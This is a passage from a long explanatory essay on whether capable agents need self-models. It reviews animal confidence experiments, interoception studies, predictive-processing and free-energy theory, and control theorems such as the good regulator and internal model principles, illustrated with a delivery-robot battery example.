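*C* is the rat's confidence that it chose correctly, τ (1.5 seconds) describes how quickly the water tends to come, and κ is the reward per second the rat can expect if it leaves. If leaving is worth one drop every 7.5 seconds, κτ is 0.2, and a rat that is 50% sure should leave after about 2.1 seconds, while one that is 90% sure should stay for 5.4. A rat that chose correctly misses about a quarter of the drops if it leaves at 2.1 seconds and about 3% if it leaves at 5.4.

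All ten rats behaved much as the formula predicts. The longer they waited, the more likely they were to be right. When the mixture was easier, they waited longer after a correct choice and less time after a wrong one. The theory explains the shorter waits after wrong choices. A rat gets an 80:20 mixture wrong only when its impression of the smell is badly off, and even then the impression is usually only just on the wrong side of 50:50, so the rat is unsure and doesn't wait long.

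The researchers then silenced part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, with the drug muscimol. They analysed four rats in which the drug had reached the right place. These rats chose between the odours as accurately as before, and their average waiting time was unchanged. But their waiting times now differed much less between right and wrong answers, because they left too early when they were right and stayed too long when they were wrong. In forecasting terms, their average confidence was the same but its discrimination had fallen.

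Five other rats served as an accidental control, because the tubes that delivered the drug had missed their target. In three, the tubes sat too far to the side, and the drug had no effect. In the other two, the tubes reached the piriform cortex, which processes smell, and those rats became worse at telling the odours apart. So the main result isn't a general effect of the drug. The result leaves open whether the orbitofrontal cortex calculates confidence or only uses a signal from elsewhere, though Lak and colleagues think the latter is more likely.

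A rat can lose track of its confidence and still earn most of the available reward. Suppose the example above has two equally common kinds of trial, one in which the rat is 50% sure and one in which it is 90% sure, with about three seconds of other activity per trial. By a rough calculation for this invented schedule, a rat that always waited 3.7 seconds, the average of the two best waits, would collect only about 5% less water per second than one that adjusted its wait to its confidence.

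### Monkeys betting on their own memories

Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues, in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, found a similar separation in memory. They showed two macaques a series of four pictures, then a test picture next to a "not seen" symbol. The monkey chose the picture if it had been in the series and the symbol if it had not, then placed a high or low bet on its answer. The monkeys bet high more often after correct answers than after wrong ones. They answered more slowly when they were wrong and could have used that as a cue, but their bets did not follow their response times.

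Brain scans showed two areas of the monkeys' frontal lobes that were more active before high bets, one for the first three pictures in the series and the other for the last. The researchers silenced each area with muscimol in nine sessions. Silencing the first area made the monkeys' bets a poorer guide to their accuracy on the earlier pictures, and silencing the second did the same for the last picture. Recognition itself did not get worse in either case, and injections of salt water had no effect on the bets.

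Two monkeys make a small sample, but later studies using other methods support the same conclusion. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) studied monkeys with brain lesions and found that judging one's own memory depends on the upper part of the prefrontal cortex but not on the orbitofrontal cortex, the region that mattered for the rats' confidence about smells. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* (2022) disrupted a nearby prefrontal area with magnetic pulses and found that it supports confidence judgments independently of task performance. The monkeys' ability to judge their memory was also largely separate from their ability to judge their perception. A monkey therefore seems to have separate abilities for judging different kinds of uncertainty, and it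 can lose one while keeping the others.

### The sure bet and its critics

Another common test of confidence lets an animal skip a question and take a "sure bet", a small but certain reward. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes a version in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. A correct answer earned a larger reward, and the sure bet was available on only some trials. Monkeys that know when they are unsure should take the sure bet at those times.

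However, an animal can pass this test by learning which displays are difficult, without any information about its own state at that moment. If a monkey gets 95% of easy displays and 60% of hard ones right, the two are equally common, and the sure bet gives three-quarters of the full reward, then the monkey averages 0.775 of the full reward per trial by always answering and 0.85 by taking the sure bet on every hard display. To use the second strategy, it only needs to have learned that answering on hazy displays brings less reward on average.

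Lak and colleagues also point out that on any trial the animal either answers or opts out, so researchers never see both its choice and its confidence. It may opt out because its attention or motivation has dropped. An animal that notices its attention slipping is monitoring an internal state, but poor attention could also make it opt out without any monitoring. In one experiment they cite, inactivating the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, made monkeys opt out more often without making them worse at the task. A loss of confidence would explain this, but so would reduced attention or less willingness to take risks.

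The first objection is weaker against the rats' waiting times. If a rat judged its chances by the mixture alone, it would wait equally long after right and wrong answers to the same mixture, but the rats did not. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* (2019) also found that waiting times reflect rats' confidence much more accurately than reaction times do. A rat's impression of the same mixture varies from trial to trial, and the rat acts on how reliable that impression is. Some would object that the rat is consulting only this impression, which is about the world. Acting on its reliability is still enough for self-monitoring, though not for a self-model.

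### Gut feelings at the card table

The best-known evidence that bodily signals help people make decisions is weaker than any of the evidence above. In the Iowa gambling task, people draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but carry larger losses, so people who keep choosing them lose money overall. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported in the 1990s that healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, even before they could say which decks were risky. According to the somatic marker hypothesis, bodily signals steer people away from bad choices before they understand why. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, can lose this link between arousal and choice, and they repeatedly fail to learn from losses although their intellect is normal. But the damage could also impair learning from losses in other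 ways.

In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued that the players had known more than Bechara's questions revealed. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they thought the original experimenters' open-ended questions about what players knew and felt were too vague. In their own questionnaire, players rated every deck, gave reasons, and estimated its average result and how many losses to expect in ten cards. If players already know which decks are bad, they can avoid them without relying on a bodily signal such as sweating.

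In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013), Fernie and Tunney measured players' sweating and asked them every ten cards what they knew about the decks. Players did well, and from around the 20th card most had some idea which decks were good. They did not sweat differently for good and bad decks, either before or after they could describe the difference. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) used a different task, in which the payoffs changed over time, and its data did not support the hypothesis either.

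Overall, there does seem to be some association between sweating before a choice and success at the task. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences in players' success. The correlation doesn't show whether sweating guides the choice or merely accompanies it, since someone who already knows that a deck is dangerous may well sweat when reaching for it.

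### Heartbeats on a trading floor

Kandasamy, Garfinkel and colleagues (2016), in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, studied gut feelings in financial trading, where mistakes are expensive. They gave the heartbeat-counting test to 18 male traders at a hedge fund, whose average accuracy score was 78, compared with 67 for 48 men of similar age who did not trade. Among the traders, differences in the score accounted for 27% of the variation in profits and 34% in how long they had been in the business.

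Kandasamy and colleagues suggest that traders who can't sense their bodies well tend to fail and leave the markets. Beginners scored 69 on average, about the same as the comparison group, while traders with more than eight years' experience scored 85 and varied less. But there were only five beginners and eight veterans, and the researchers did not follow anyone to see who left. Successful traders might also get fitter, or become better at the task for some other reason. After controlling for heart rate, heart-rate variability and body mass, the researchers found that the scores still predicted profit and experience, but they accept that a field study like this can't establish causes. *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, a sympathetic commentary, concedes that without supporting evidence from brain research the correlation could have been a fluke.

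A more basic problem is that guessing can greatly raise a score on the counting test. Suppose a man's heart beats 44 times in 40 seconds. If he feels nothing but assumes a rate of 70 beats a minute and judges the interval correctly, he will answer 47, which scores 93% on the formula used for the traders. If he feels 30 beats and reports only those, he scores 62%. *Cardiac Interoceptive Accuracy* (Ferentzi, Vig and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work showing that scores fall sharply when experimenters tell people to report only the beats they clearly feel. Meta-analyses also show that people who are good at counting heartbeats tend to be good at counting things they see, according to *Heartbeat perception is causally linked to frontal delta oscillations* (2025).

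Guessing may not explain all of the traders' advantage. The comparison group included 16 medical students, who presumably knew how fast hearts beat, and they averaged only 66. But traders make quick numerical estimates under time pressure all day, and that skill also helps in the counting task.

The traders also took a second test, matching tones to their heartbeats. Their scores did not predict their profits, their experience or their scores on the counting test. This is only weak evidence against the study, because the second test is also poor. *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments Suggest the Two‐Alternative Heartbeat Detection Task* (Adams, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) pooled data from 381 people who had used a phone app to shift a series of tones until it seemed to match their heartbeats. Only 55 of them did so consistently enough to show that they could feel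 their hearts. Among the 43 who felt each beat at a steady delay, at least 54% felt it at a moment that matched neither of the delays used in the standard test. That test could therefore class them as unable to feel their heartbeats when they can.

When Ferentzi and colleagues gave 73 young adults three different heartbeat tests, between 12% and 29% passed each test, but only one person passed all three. Because the results of these tests agree so little, we can't tell from the trader study whether sensing the body makes people better at taking risks.

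### Which abilities fail and which survive

The causal experiments suggest that having a skill is separate from managing its use. Without the relevant signal, cyclists could still produce power, rats could still tell odours apart and monkeys could still recognize pictures. But the cyclists paced themselves worse, the rats were worse at persisting when it was worthwhile and stopping when it was not, and the monkeys' bets became a poorer guide to which of their memories they could trust. Most people who can't feel pain fail to protect themselves from injury, although the PRDM12 patients show that the damage varies, and nobody yet understands why.

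The harm seems to grow with time. The drugged cyclists finished no slower, and the example of the waiting rat suggests a loss of a few per cent. The severe damage appears in people who have gone without pain for years, because an injury they don't notice today makes the next one more likely. This fits the idea that self-monitoring matters more over longer horizons, but comparing cyclists on a drug with people who have a genetic disorder is a weak test of it. None of these experiments removed the same signal in both a short and a long task.

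None of them isolated the forecasting that a self-model requires, either. They removed or weakened current signals, and a fixed rule that used such a signal would have failed in the same way. The ability may return without the inner sense if something outside the body replaces the missing signal, as when a glucose monitor warns a person with diabetes who no longer feels low blood sugar. Knowing how accurate one's inner sense is may matter even less. The London traders also rated how accurately they had counted their heartbeats, and those ratings were unrelated to their actual accuracy, their profits or their years in the job.

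## Does predictive-processing theory show that a self-model is necessary?

The experiments on cyclists, rats and monkeys didn't test forecasting. Predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience, holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, including input from its own body, and reduces the error either by revising the prediction or by acting. The theory explains why predicting its own states is useful to an agent. But even if every brain works this way, the theory doesn't establish that every agent capable of long tasks must predict its own states, partly because its mathematics fits a simple feedback device just as well.

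### Revising a belief about the battery

Predictive processing starts from a generative model, which combines two sets of probabilities. The prior gives the probability of each state of the world, or of the body, before new evidence arrives. The likelihood gives the probability of each sensory reading given a particular state. Together they can generate simulated readings, which is why the model is called generative. Perception works in the opposite direction, using Bayes' theorem to infer which states probably caused an actual reading. The prediction error is the difference between the actual reading and the one the model predicted.

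Suppose the delivery robot has counted the kilometres since its last charge and estimates that it has 50% left. Estimates of this kind are typically off by 10 points (one standard deviation). Its battery gauge, which is typically off by 5 points, now reads 20%. How far the robot should change its mind depends on precision, the estimated reliability of each source, which is one divided by the variance. The precision is 1/10² = 0.01 for the old estimate and 1/5² = 0.04 for the gauge. Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, give the rule for the simplest case, with a single steady quantity and normally distributed errors:

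new estimate = old estimate + [gauge precision / (gauge precision + old precision)] × prediction error

The prediction error is −30 points and the gauge gets 80% of the weight, so the new estimate is 50 − 24 = 26%. Because the two precisions add up to 0.05, the new estimate is typically off by only about 4.5 points.

Now suppose the gauge is just as accurate, but the robot believes the readings are typically off by 20 points. The table shows how this mistake affects the robot's choice between the short route, which completes one delivery and is almost certain to succeed, and the long route, which completes three but uses 30 points of charge.

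| Gauge error the robot assumes | Weight on the gauge | New estimate of charge | Believed chance of finishing the long route | Expected deliveries on the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (correct) | 80% | 26% | 19% | 0.6 |
| 20 points (wrong) | 20% | 44% | 94% | 2.8 |

The first robot takes the short route, while the second takes the long one and, if its charge really is 26%, stops 1.6 km before the charger. The second robot would have needed 16 independent readings of 20% to reach the estimate that the first reached with one. A robot that makes the opposite mistake and trusts a bad gauge will take the short route after a single stray reading of 20% from a half-full battery, and will lose two deliveries.

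Precision is therefore self-knowledge, since the gauge's quality is a fact about the robot, not the street. But the manufacturer could test the gauge once and store the result. The robot has to keep estimating precision only if the gauge's reliability changes, as the reliability of a rat's impression of a smell does from one trial to the next.

According to the theory, the brain runs updates like this at many levels. Each area of the cortex sends predictions to the area below it and receives precision-weighted errors in return, until the errors are as small as they can be. Chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine may set the precision. Stephan and colleagues report general agreement that errors travel up and predictions travel down, but concede that definitive proof is still missing.

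### Predictions that act as set points

An agent can also get rid of a prediction error by acting. Someone dazzled by a lamp can switch it off or turn away. In active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with action, a goal is a prediction that the agent makes come true. The brain predicts a body temperature of about 37°C, and the body shivers or sweats until the prediction is right.

This works only if the brain holds on to the prediction instead of revising it to match the evidence. Stephan and colleagues therefore fix the belief at a set point μ and let action move the bodily variable *x* towards it. In their simplest version, ignoring noise,

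rate of change of *x* = −(π/λ) × (*x* − μ)

Here π is the precision of the belief that the body should be at μ, and λ describes how slowly the body responds. Blood oxygen has a narrow safe range, so it gets a high precision and a fast correction, while blood pressure can vary more. If a disturbance pushes *x* 1.5 units away from its set point, about 0.55 units of the deviation remain after a time λ when π is 1, and only about 0.03 units when π is 4. But high precision also makes the body react more strongly to noise in its sensors.

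Several researchers have applied these ideas to the inner organs and call the result interoceptive inference. In 2012, Anil Seth and colleagues proposed that the anterior insula compares signals from the body with copies of the brain's commands to the body. Later accounts, including those of Seth and of Lisa Feldman Barrett and Kyle Simmons, replaced the commands with predictions. For example, higher brain regions predict a faster heartbeat, and lower-level reflexes produce one. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* describes such predictions as set points that control the reflexes and guide behaviour. Some anatomical evidence supports this view. The regions thought to issue the predictions lack a well-formed layer IV, the layer of cortex that usually receives prediction errors from below, which could explain why errors do little to change their predictions. But Stephan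 and colleagues accept that nobody knows how these regions divide the work, and that the wiring differs between species.

Engineers have long used the equation above outside neuroscience. They call a device that follows it a proportional controller, with gain π and target μ, and can build one from a sensor and an amplifier. The device makes no forecasts. Stephan and colleagues call μ a "prior belief", and the term links the reflex to other parts of their theory, but the reflex is still the kind of self-monitoring a thermostat does, not a self-model.

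### What a forecast adds

Stephan and colleagues also simulated what happens when a higher level changes the set point in advance. An imaginary bodily variable, *x*, starts at a set point of 1. A disturbance lowers it by 1.5, and the reflex brings it back. The higher level then predicts another disturbance in the same direction and raises the set point to 2, so *x* rises before the second disturbance arrives. That disturbance lowers *x* to about 0.5. Without the higher set point, *x* would have dropped to about −0.5, closer to the danger threshold.

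The higher level can predict that the third disturbance is coming but not whether it will push *x* up or down. Moving the set point could therefore make matters worse, so the higher level raises the precision from 1 to 4 beforehand instead. The disturbance pushes *x* just as far as before, but *x* recovers much faster, which leaves the body safer if another disturbance follows soon.

The simulation shows two ways of using a forecast but not how an agent gets one, because the researchers supplied the forecasts by hand and didn't model the level that would produce them. A timer could have raised the set point at the right moment, just as the mouse's clock triggers drinking before sleep. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) gives another example, of horses growing their winter coats in response to the changing length of the day, without deciding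 anything about the winter.

Alec Tschantz, Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues went further in simulations published in 2022, which modelled homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control of the body within active inference. All three kinds of control serve to reduce the gap between expected and actual sensations from the body, but each corresponds to a different generative model. A homeostatic reflex needs only an expected reading. For allostatic control, which acts before the reading changes, an agent also needs to link present cues to later bodily states. Goal-directed control requires it to work out what different actions would lead to. The simulations are useful for showing what each kind of control involves, but they only compare designs within active inference, so they can't show whether a design from outside the theory would do the same job with less modelling.

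### Planning for a body that will have changed

The best argument for self-models in this literature is about delay. An hour in strong sun raises body temperature straight away but causes dehydration only later, when there may be no water nearby. An agent that waits for the error signal will sometimes get it too late to do anything. Stephan and colleagues list four things that an agent has to estimate to value an action properly:

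- the current state of its body
- the current state of its surroundings
- how both will develop
- how close the action will keep the body to its set points over time

They conclude that anticipatory control of the body "necessarily requires a model capable of generating predictions". *A good review of allostasis and control theory applied to physiology* reproduces a 2022 abstract by Eli Sennesh, Barrett and colleagues that makes much the same claim. Neither claim is a theorem. The conclusion is true by definition if "anticipatory" means "based on a forecast", but the mouse's clock is a counterexample if it means only "before the need arises".

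The argument is stronger when the situation is new. People can buy ingredients for dinner before they are hungry, or cook at home when they are hungry even though a takeaway would end the hunger sooner. In active inference, an agent makes such choices by scoring each plan by its expected free energy, which combines risk and ambiguity. Risk measures how far predicted outcomes differ from preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew what was causing them. The agent favours plans that score low on both, so it will sometimes act just to find something out.

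The robot with a well-judged gauge can benefit from such an action. It estimates a 19% chance of finishing the long route, so it takes the short one and expects one delivery. If it could first test its battery perfectly, it would take the long route in the 19% of cases where it could finish and the short one otherwise, expecting about 1.4 deliveries. The test is worth running if the robot gives up less than about 0.4 of a delivery to run it. A robot can make this calculation only if it represents its charge, its uncertainty about that charge and how much charge each route will use.

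Long plans also make an agent's judgment of its own reliability more important. Suppose each step of a plan works 90% of the time, but the agent believes it works 99% of the time. This error hardly matters for a single step, but if a plan has 20 steps that must all work, the agent expects to succeed 82% of the time and actually succeeds 12% of the time. It will take on jobs that it should have refused, shortened, or handed to someone else. Stephan and colleagues call confidence that an action will have its intended effect "action precision", but they left it out of their simulation.

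So an agent that faces new tasks, has variable internal states and gets late feedback has a lot to gain from a self-model. This is a strong argument that a self-model is useful, but showing that it is necessary would require ruling out other ways of getting the same information, such as asking a dispatcher who knows the robot's battery level and routes.

### Fatigue and mood as judgments of one's own control

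Two theories describe how the brain might estimate whether its own actions work. In the first, Stephan and colleagues suggest that chronic fatigue is the brain's judgment that its control over the body is failing. When the brain acts to correct a bodily state, the prediction error should shrink. If the error stays the same or grows, a monitoring level above the regulating circuits infers that the effort is useless, and the person feels fatigued.

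The theory distinguishes this feeling from ordinary tiredness. After a hard run, the by-products of exercise have moved away from their set points, and rest brings them back, so the brain's remedy works. In chronic illness, rest may change nothing. Fatigue can still be useful at first because it saves energy for the immune system and gives an unfavourable environment time to improve. But if the remedy keeps failing, the person may come to believe that they have little control over anything, and depression may follow. Stephan and colleagues don't claim that this always happens or that it explains all depression.

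In 2016 the allostatic self-efficacy theory had no worked-out model of the monitoring level, only a suggestion of where it might be in the brain, based on an analogy with research on perception and memory. *Refining the Allostatic Self-Efficacy Theory of Fatigue and Depression Using Causal Inference* has since developed the theory further, but the theory remains a hypothesis about a symptom that probably has several causes.

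Even if the brain works this way, an agent can notice that an effort is failing by comparing the present error with the error a few moments ago, without forecasting its own state. The software agent that waited 81 turns for a reply could have used such a check. The broader belief "nothing I try will work" is closer to a self-model, since it predicts the results of actions the person hasn't tried. It can also do the most harm. A bad self-model can be worse than none, because a person who expects to fail stops trying and then never gets the evidence that would correct the expectation.

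The second theory concerns mood. In 2021, Casper Hesp and colleagues proposed that good and bad feelings reflect an agent's confidence in its action model, which is its set of beliefs about what its actions will do. Confidence rises when events match the agent's plans and falls when they don't, and the agent uses it to decide how firmly to commit to its next choice. They tested the idea on a simulated agent that learned to navigate a T-shaped maze and then had to adapt to a reversal. *Consciousness in active inference* builds a theory of subjective experience on similar estimates, which range from the fit of a single movement to a person's expected control over life in general. According to *Metacognitive Feelings*, this sort of theory is compatible with the view that emotions come from regulating the body, since the two are explanations at different levels.

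Such a running score is attractive for long tasks because it takes little computation and works in any environment. But it is crude, because an agent that has just failed at one job may have low confidence and be too cautious about the next, even if it is good at that one. The maze simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but an agent with another way of detecting that the maze had changed, such as a count of recent failures, might have coped as well.

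### Which organisms need to imagine alternatives

Corcoran and colleagues ask when an organism needs more than a reflex, and describe three imaginary creatures based loosely on the bacterium *E. coli*. The simplest expects to be surrounded by nutrients. When its receptors detect more than a moment ago, it keeps swimming, and when they detect less, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It can't remember where it has been or tell a brief fluctuation from a real decline, but it usually stays close to food.

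The second creature has an internal clock and a slower level of processing above the first. At night its surroundings become cold and thick, so swimming takes more energy. It comes to associate one phase of its clock with high energy use, and moves its energy-intensive chemical work to the warmer hours. Its expectations are right on average but sometimes wrong, for instance on an unusually cold morning. The creature can only adjust these expectations slowly, so the clock becomes a handicap when conditions change suddenly, as they do for a traveller who leaves a European winter for an Australian summer.

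The third creature can simulate what it would sense if it acted differently, or if the world were different. It might compare a sunny world, where sunlight dries up patches of food and tumbling is dangerous, with a shady one. It can prepare a backup plan and act to find out which world it is in. Corcoran and colleagues call this counterfactual inference and argue that only creatures capable of it count as cognitive. They cite evidence for it in rodents, primates and the crow family, but they would count bacteria as cognitive too if experiments showed that bacteria gather information to plan their next search for food.

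A counterfactual model therefore helps when conditions are new, ambiguous or changing quickly. In stable conditions, simpler designs do as well and save the time and energy that planning takes. Corcoran and colleagues say that organisms of very different complexity can in principle be equally good models of the same environment, and that natural selection has sometimes simplified the descendants of complex ancestors. This counts against the idea that competence in general requires a self-model.

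They do describe one creature that could not last. It responds to scarce food only by slowing its metabolism further as nutrients decline, until it starves. It is sensitive to its own state throughout, but it dies because it never acts on the outside world.

Even the third creature could simulate only things outside itself, such as the sunlight and food in the example. Corcoran and colleagues argue that planning over longer periods would also have to cover the body, because a plan's value depends on how it affects the planner's internal state. This is true of an animal that gets hungry as it travels. But a robot that always starts with a full battery and never travels far enough to drain it could plan with only a model of the streets.

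### From existing to having a model

Some theorists make a much more ambitious argument, which would imply that every living thing needs a model. Karl Friston's free-energy principle begins with the observation that an organism survives only by staying within a narrow range of states. A fish on land, for example, is in a very improbable state for a fish. Friston measures this improbability as surprise, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of a sensory state. A state with a 50% probability has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a 1% probability has a surprise of about 4.6.

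An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It could calculate its free energy, which is never smaller than its surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. Anything that does this over time behaves as if it were improving a generative model of the causes of its sensations. Defenders of the free-energy principle conclude that every organism embodies such a model simply by continuing to exist.

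One objection is that the free-energy principle applies too broadly to show that a self-model is necessary. If it applies to a bacterium because the bacterium stays alive, it applies equally to the robot with a battery forecast, the robot with a 30% rule and the robot whose operator charges it every night, as long as they all keep running. We therefore can't use it to determine which of them needs a self-model. Corcoran and colleagues, who support the principle, accept most of the premises of this objection. They write that the principle entails no particular claims about cognition, and that a system may behave as if it minimises free energy without performing any such computation.

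An older objection is that an agent that wants to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders reply that the agent would get hungry, and since it expects to be fed, its prediction error would grow until it left. This answers the objection, but only by assuming that the agent expects to be fed. Different expectations would lead to different behaviour, so a theorist can predict little from the principle of avoiding surprise without specifying what the agent expects.

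The principle also faces technical doubts. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis that aimed to put it on firmer ground, says the principle began as "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) has a long appendix on the principle's assumptions and on disagreements among people who work on it about how widely it applies. Better mathematics could resolve these doubts but not the first objection, because a principle that holds for every persisting system can't distinguish between two such systems.

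### Whose model is it?

A deeper dispute is about whether the model belongs to the organism or to the scientist who describes it. It centres on the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside gives us no further information about the outside, and vice versa. For a thermostat, the blanket might consist of its temperature sensor and its switch. An engineer can write equations in which the circuit inside that boundary "infers" the temperature of the room. Even if these equations predict the thermostat's behaviour perfectly, they are the engineer's model of the thermostat and do not establish that the thermostat has a model of the room.

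Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the literature on the free-energy principle conflates these two claims. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which are tools for analysing a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in nature. Pearl blankets have good empirical support but settle few philosophical questions. Friston blankets could settle more, but only under strong assumptions that need a separate defence. The philosopher Mel Andrews similarly argues that people who read the principle's mathematics as a description of what organisms do have mistaken a model for the thing it represents.

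The replies vary in how much they concede. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about reality from a convenient tool, but they propose a continuum between the two readings rather than a sharp division. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend a realist view of the blankets. *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022) argues that the map-and-territory charge is itself a mistake. *There is no "inference within a model"* is more sceptical than Bruineberg and colleagues. It argues that the research programme that would keep blankets as mere tools has no future, and expresses doubt that either kind of blanket can settle where the mind ends.

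Even if the realists are right that organisms contain generative models in the sense the principle requires, that would do little to settle the question of self-models, since a bacterium would contain one, and so would a mouse whose body clock prompts it to drink. We would still want to know whether an agent must be able to predict its own state well enough to turn down an unfamiliar 25 km route on half a battery. The claim that it must is about a particular mechanism, and testing it requires a particular model. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* finds a deep similarity between anticipatory regulation of the body and active inference, but likewise warns that nobody can claim they are the same computation without specifying the generative model, the prediction errors and the precisions.

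Even if researchers did all this and found that every animal brain forecasts the state of its body, animals would still be a poor sample of possible agents. Many of them inherited similar brain circuits from common ancestors, so they are not all independent solutions to the same problem. An artificial agent can also rely on operators to monitor its energy reserves and recharge it, while animals evolved without such help.

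## Do any theorems prove that a capable agent must contain a self-model?

A theorem could settle the question in a way that evidence from animal brains can't, because it applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, regardless of design. Several theorems connect good performance with internal models. Most concern models of the agent's surroundings, and the oldest uses "model" in a very weak sense. A recent result does imply that some agents must keep track of their own condition, but it doesn't distinguish internal conditions, such as battery charge, from external ones, such as the weather.

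### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result is from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, whose title states the conclusion. Conant and Ashby consider a regulator that responds to the states of a system, as a control tower responds to the positions of aircraft. The state and the response together determine an outcome. They define a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

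The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. This regulator isn't optimal, because it could make outcomes more predictable by shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so we can keep only one response to each state without changing the outcomes. Conant and Ashby call the resulting regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states.

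This model may not even vary, though we would normally expect a model to predict something. We can return to the delivery robot at its junction, with its charge equally likely to be 80% or 20%.

| Strategy | Deliveries at 80% | Deliveries at 20% | Average | Entropy of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Always long | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 bit |
| Choose by charge | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |

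By the theorem's criterion, the robot that always takes the short route is the best of the three, because its result, one delivery every time, is perfectly predictable. It also counts as a "model" of its battery, although it behaves the same way at every level of charge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection. It argues that the theorem shows only that such a regulator acts deterministically, which is no evidence that it has a model of anything.

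Conant and Ashby acknowledged some of these limits. They noted that regulators that aren't models can be just as successful, though they are needlessly complex. They also conceded that "model" has so many possible definitions that someone could make almost any such claim true by choosing the right one. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, people still dispute whether their paper proves the claim in its title.

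*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader version with a better notion of a model, in which the system's states behave like beliefs that it updates on new evidence. However, an observer attributes these beliefs to the system from outside, and they may be trivial. The model is also always of the system's environment, even when the system is regulating its own internal state. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system needs a self-model even for internal regulation, where we would most expect one.

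### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a stricter result for linear systems in 1976. Wonham's summary, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), states informally that a good controller contains a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track.

Suppose the robot should drive at 5 km/h up a steady slope that takes 1 km/h off its speed. A simple controller sets the motor's push to nine times the current shortfall in speed. The robot then settles at 4.4 km/h, because it needs a shortfall of 0.6 to produce a push of 5.4. Multiplying the shortfall by 99 would raise the speed to 4.94 km/h, but the controller would react violently to every bump. The usual remedy is an integrator, which adds up the shortfall over time and uses the total as the push. The total grows until the shortfall is zero, and then stays at 6.

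The integrator counts as a model of the slope because it can hold a constant value and the slope is constant. If the road rose and fell in regular waves, the controller would need a component that oscillated at the same rate, because a controller driven by errors receives no outside signal while it is performing perfectly. It must still produce the right push at every moment, so its own state has to change in step with the road.

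This theorem does prove necessity, and it involves prediction, but its assumptions are demanding. The controller must eventually eliminate the error completely, and it must run on its own whenever the error is zero. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay, describes the theorem's assumptions, including these two, as pretty strong. Wonham himself says that the principle captures only a primitive sort of intelligence and leaves learning and problem-solving open.

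The principle also concerns the outside world. An integrator can compensate for changes in the robot without identifying them. If a weak battery cuts the motor's strength to 80%, the stored total rises to 7.5, and the robot still drives at exactly 5 km/h. The total would be the same if the motor were healthy and a steeper slope took 2.5 km/h off the robot's speed. The controller performs perfectly in both cases, but nothing in it distinguishes a weak battery from a steeper slope.

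### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, require more of a model. Their world model is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, so it can be used to predict what will happen. They prove that an observer can work out these estimates from a capable agent's choices alone, given the following assumptions:

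- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent has at least two actions, observes the full state and doesn't choose at random.
- On every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Depth is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in order, and δ is its failure rate.

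For example, suppose the robot starts at the foot of a hill with a full battery. Each time it climbs the hill, its charge gauge drops by one bar with probability *P*. It goes back down and recharges between climbs. To find out what the robot "believes" about *P*, an observer can give it an either-or goal. The robot succeeds if it either flashes its left light and then makes 25 climbs of which at most *k* lower the gauge, or flashes its right light and then makes 25 climbs of which more than *k* do.

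A capable robot commits to whichever option is more likely to succeed. If *k* is 3 and *P* is about a half, it flashes its right light, since it will almost certainly lose more than three bars. As the observer raises *k*, the robot switches to its left light when *k* is near the median number of bars lost, so dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of *P*. The flash is one subgoal and each climb adds two, so 25 climbs make a goal of depth 51.

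The theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

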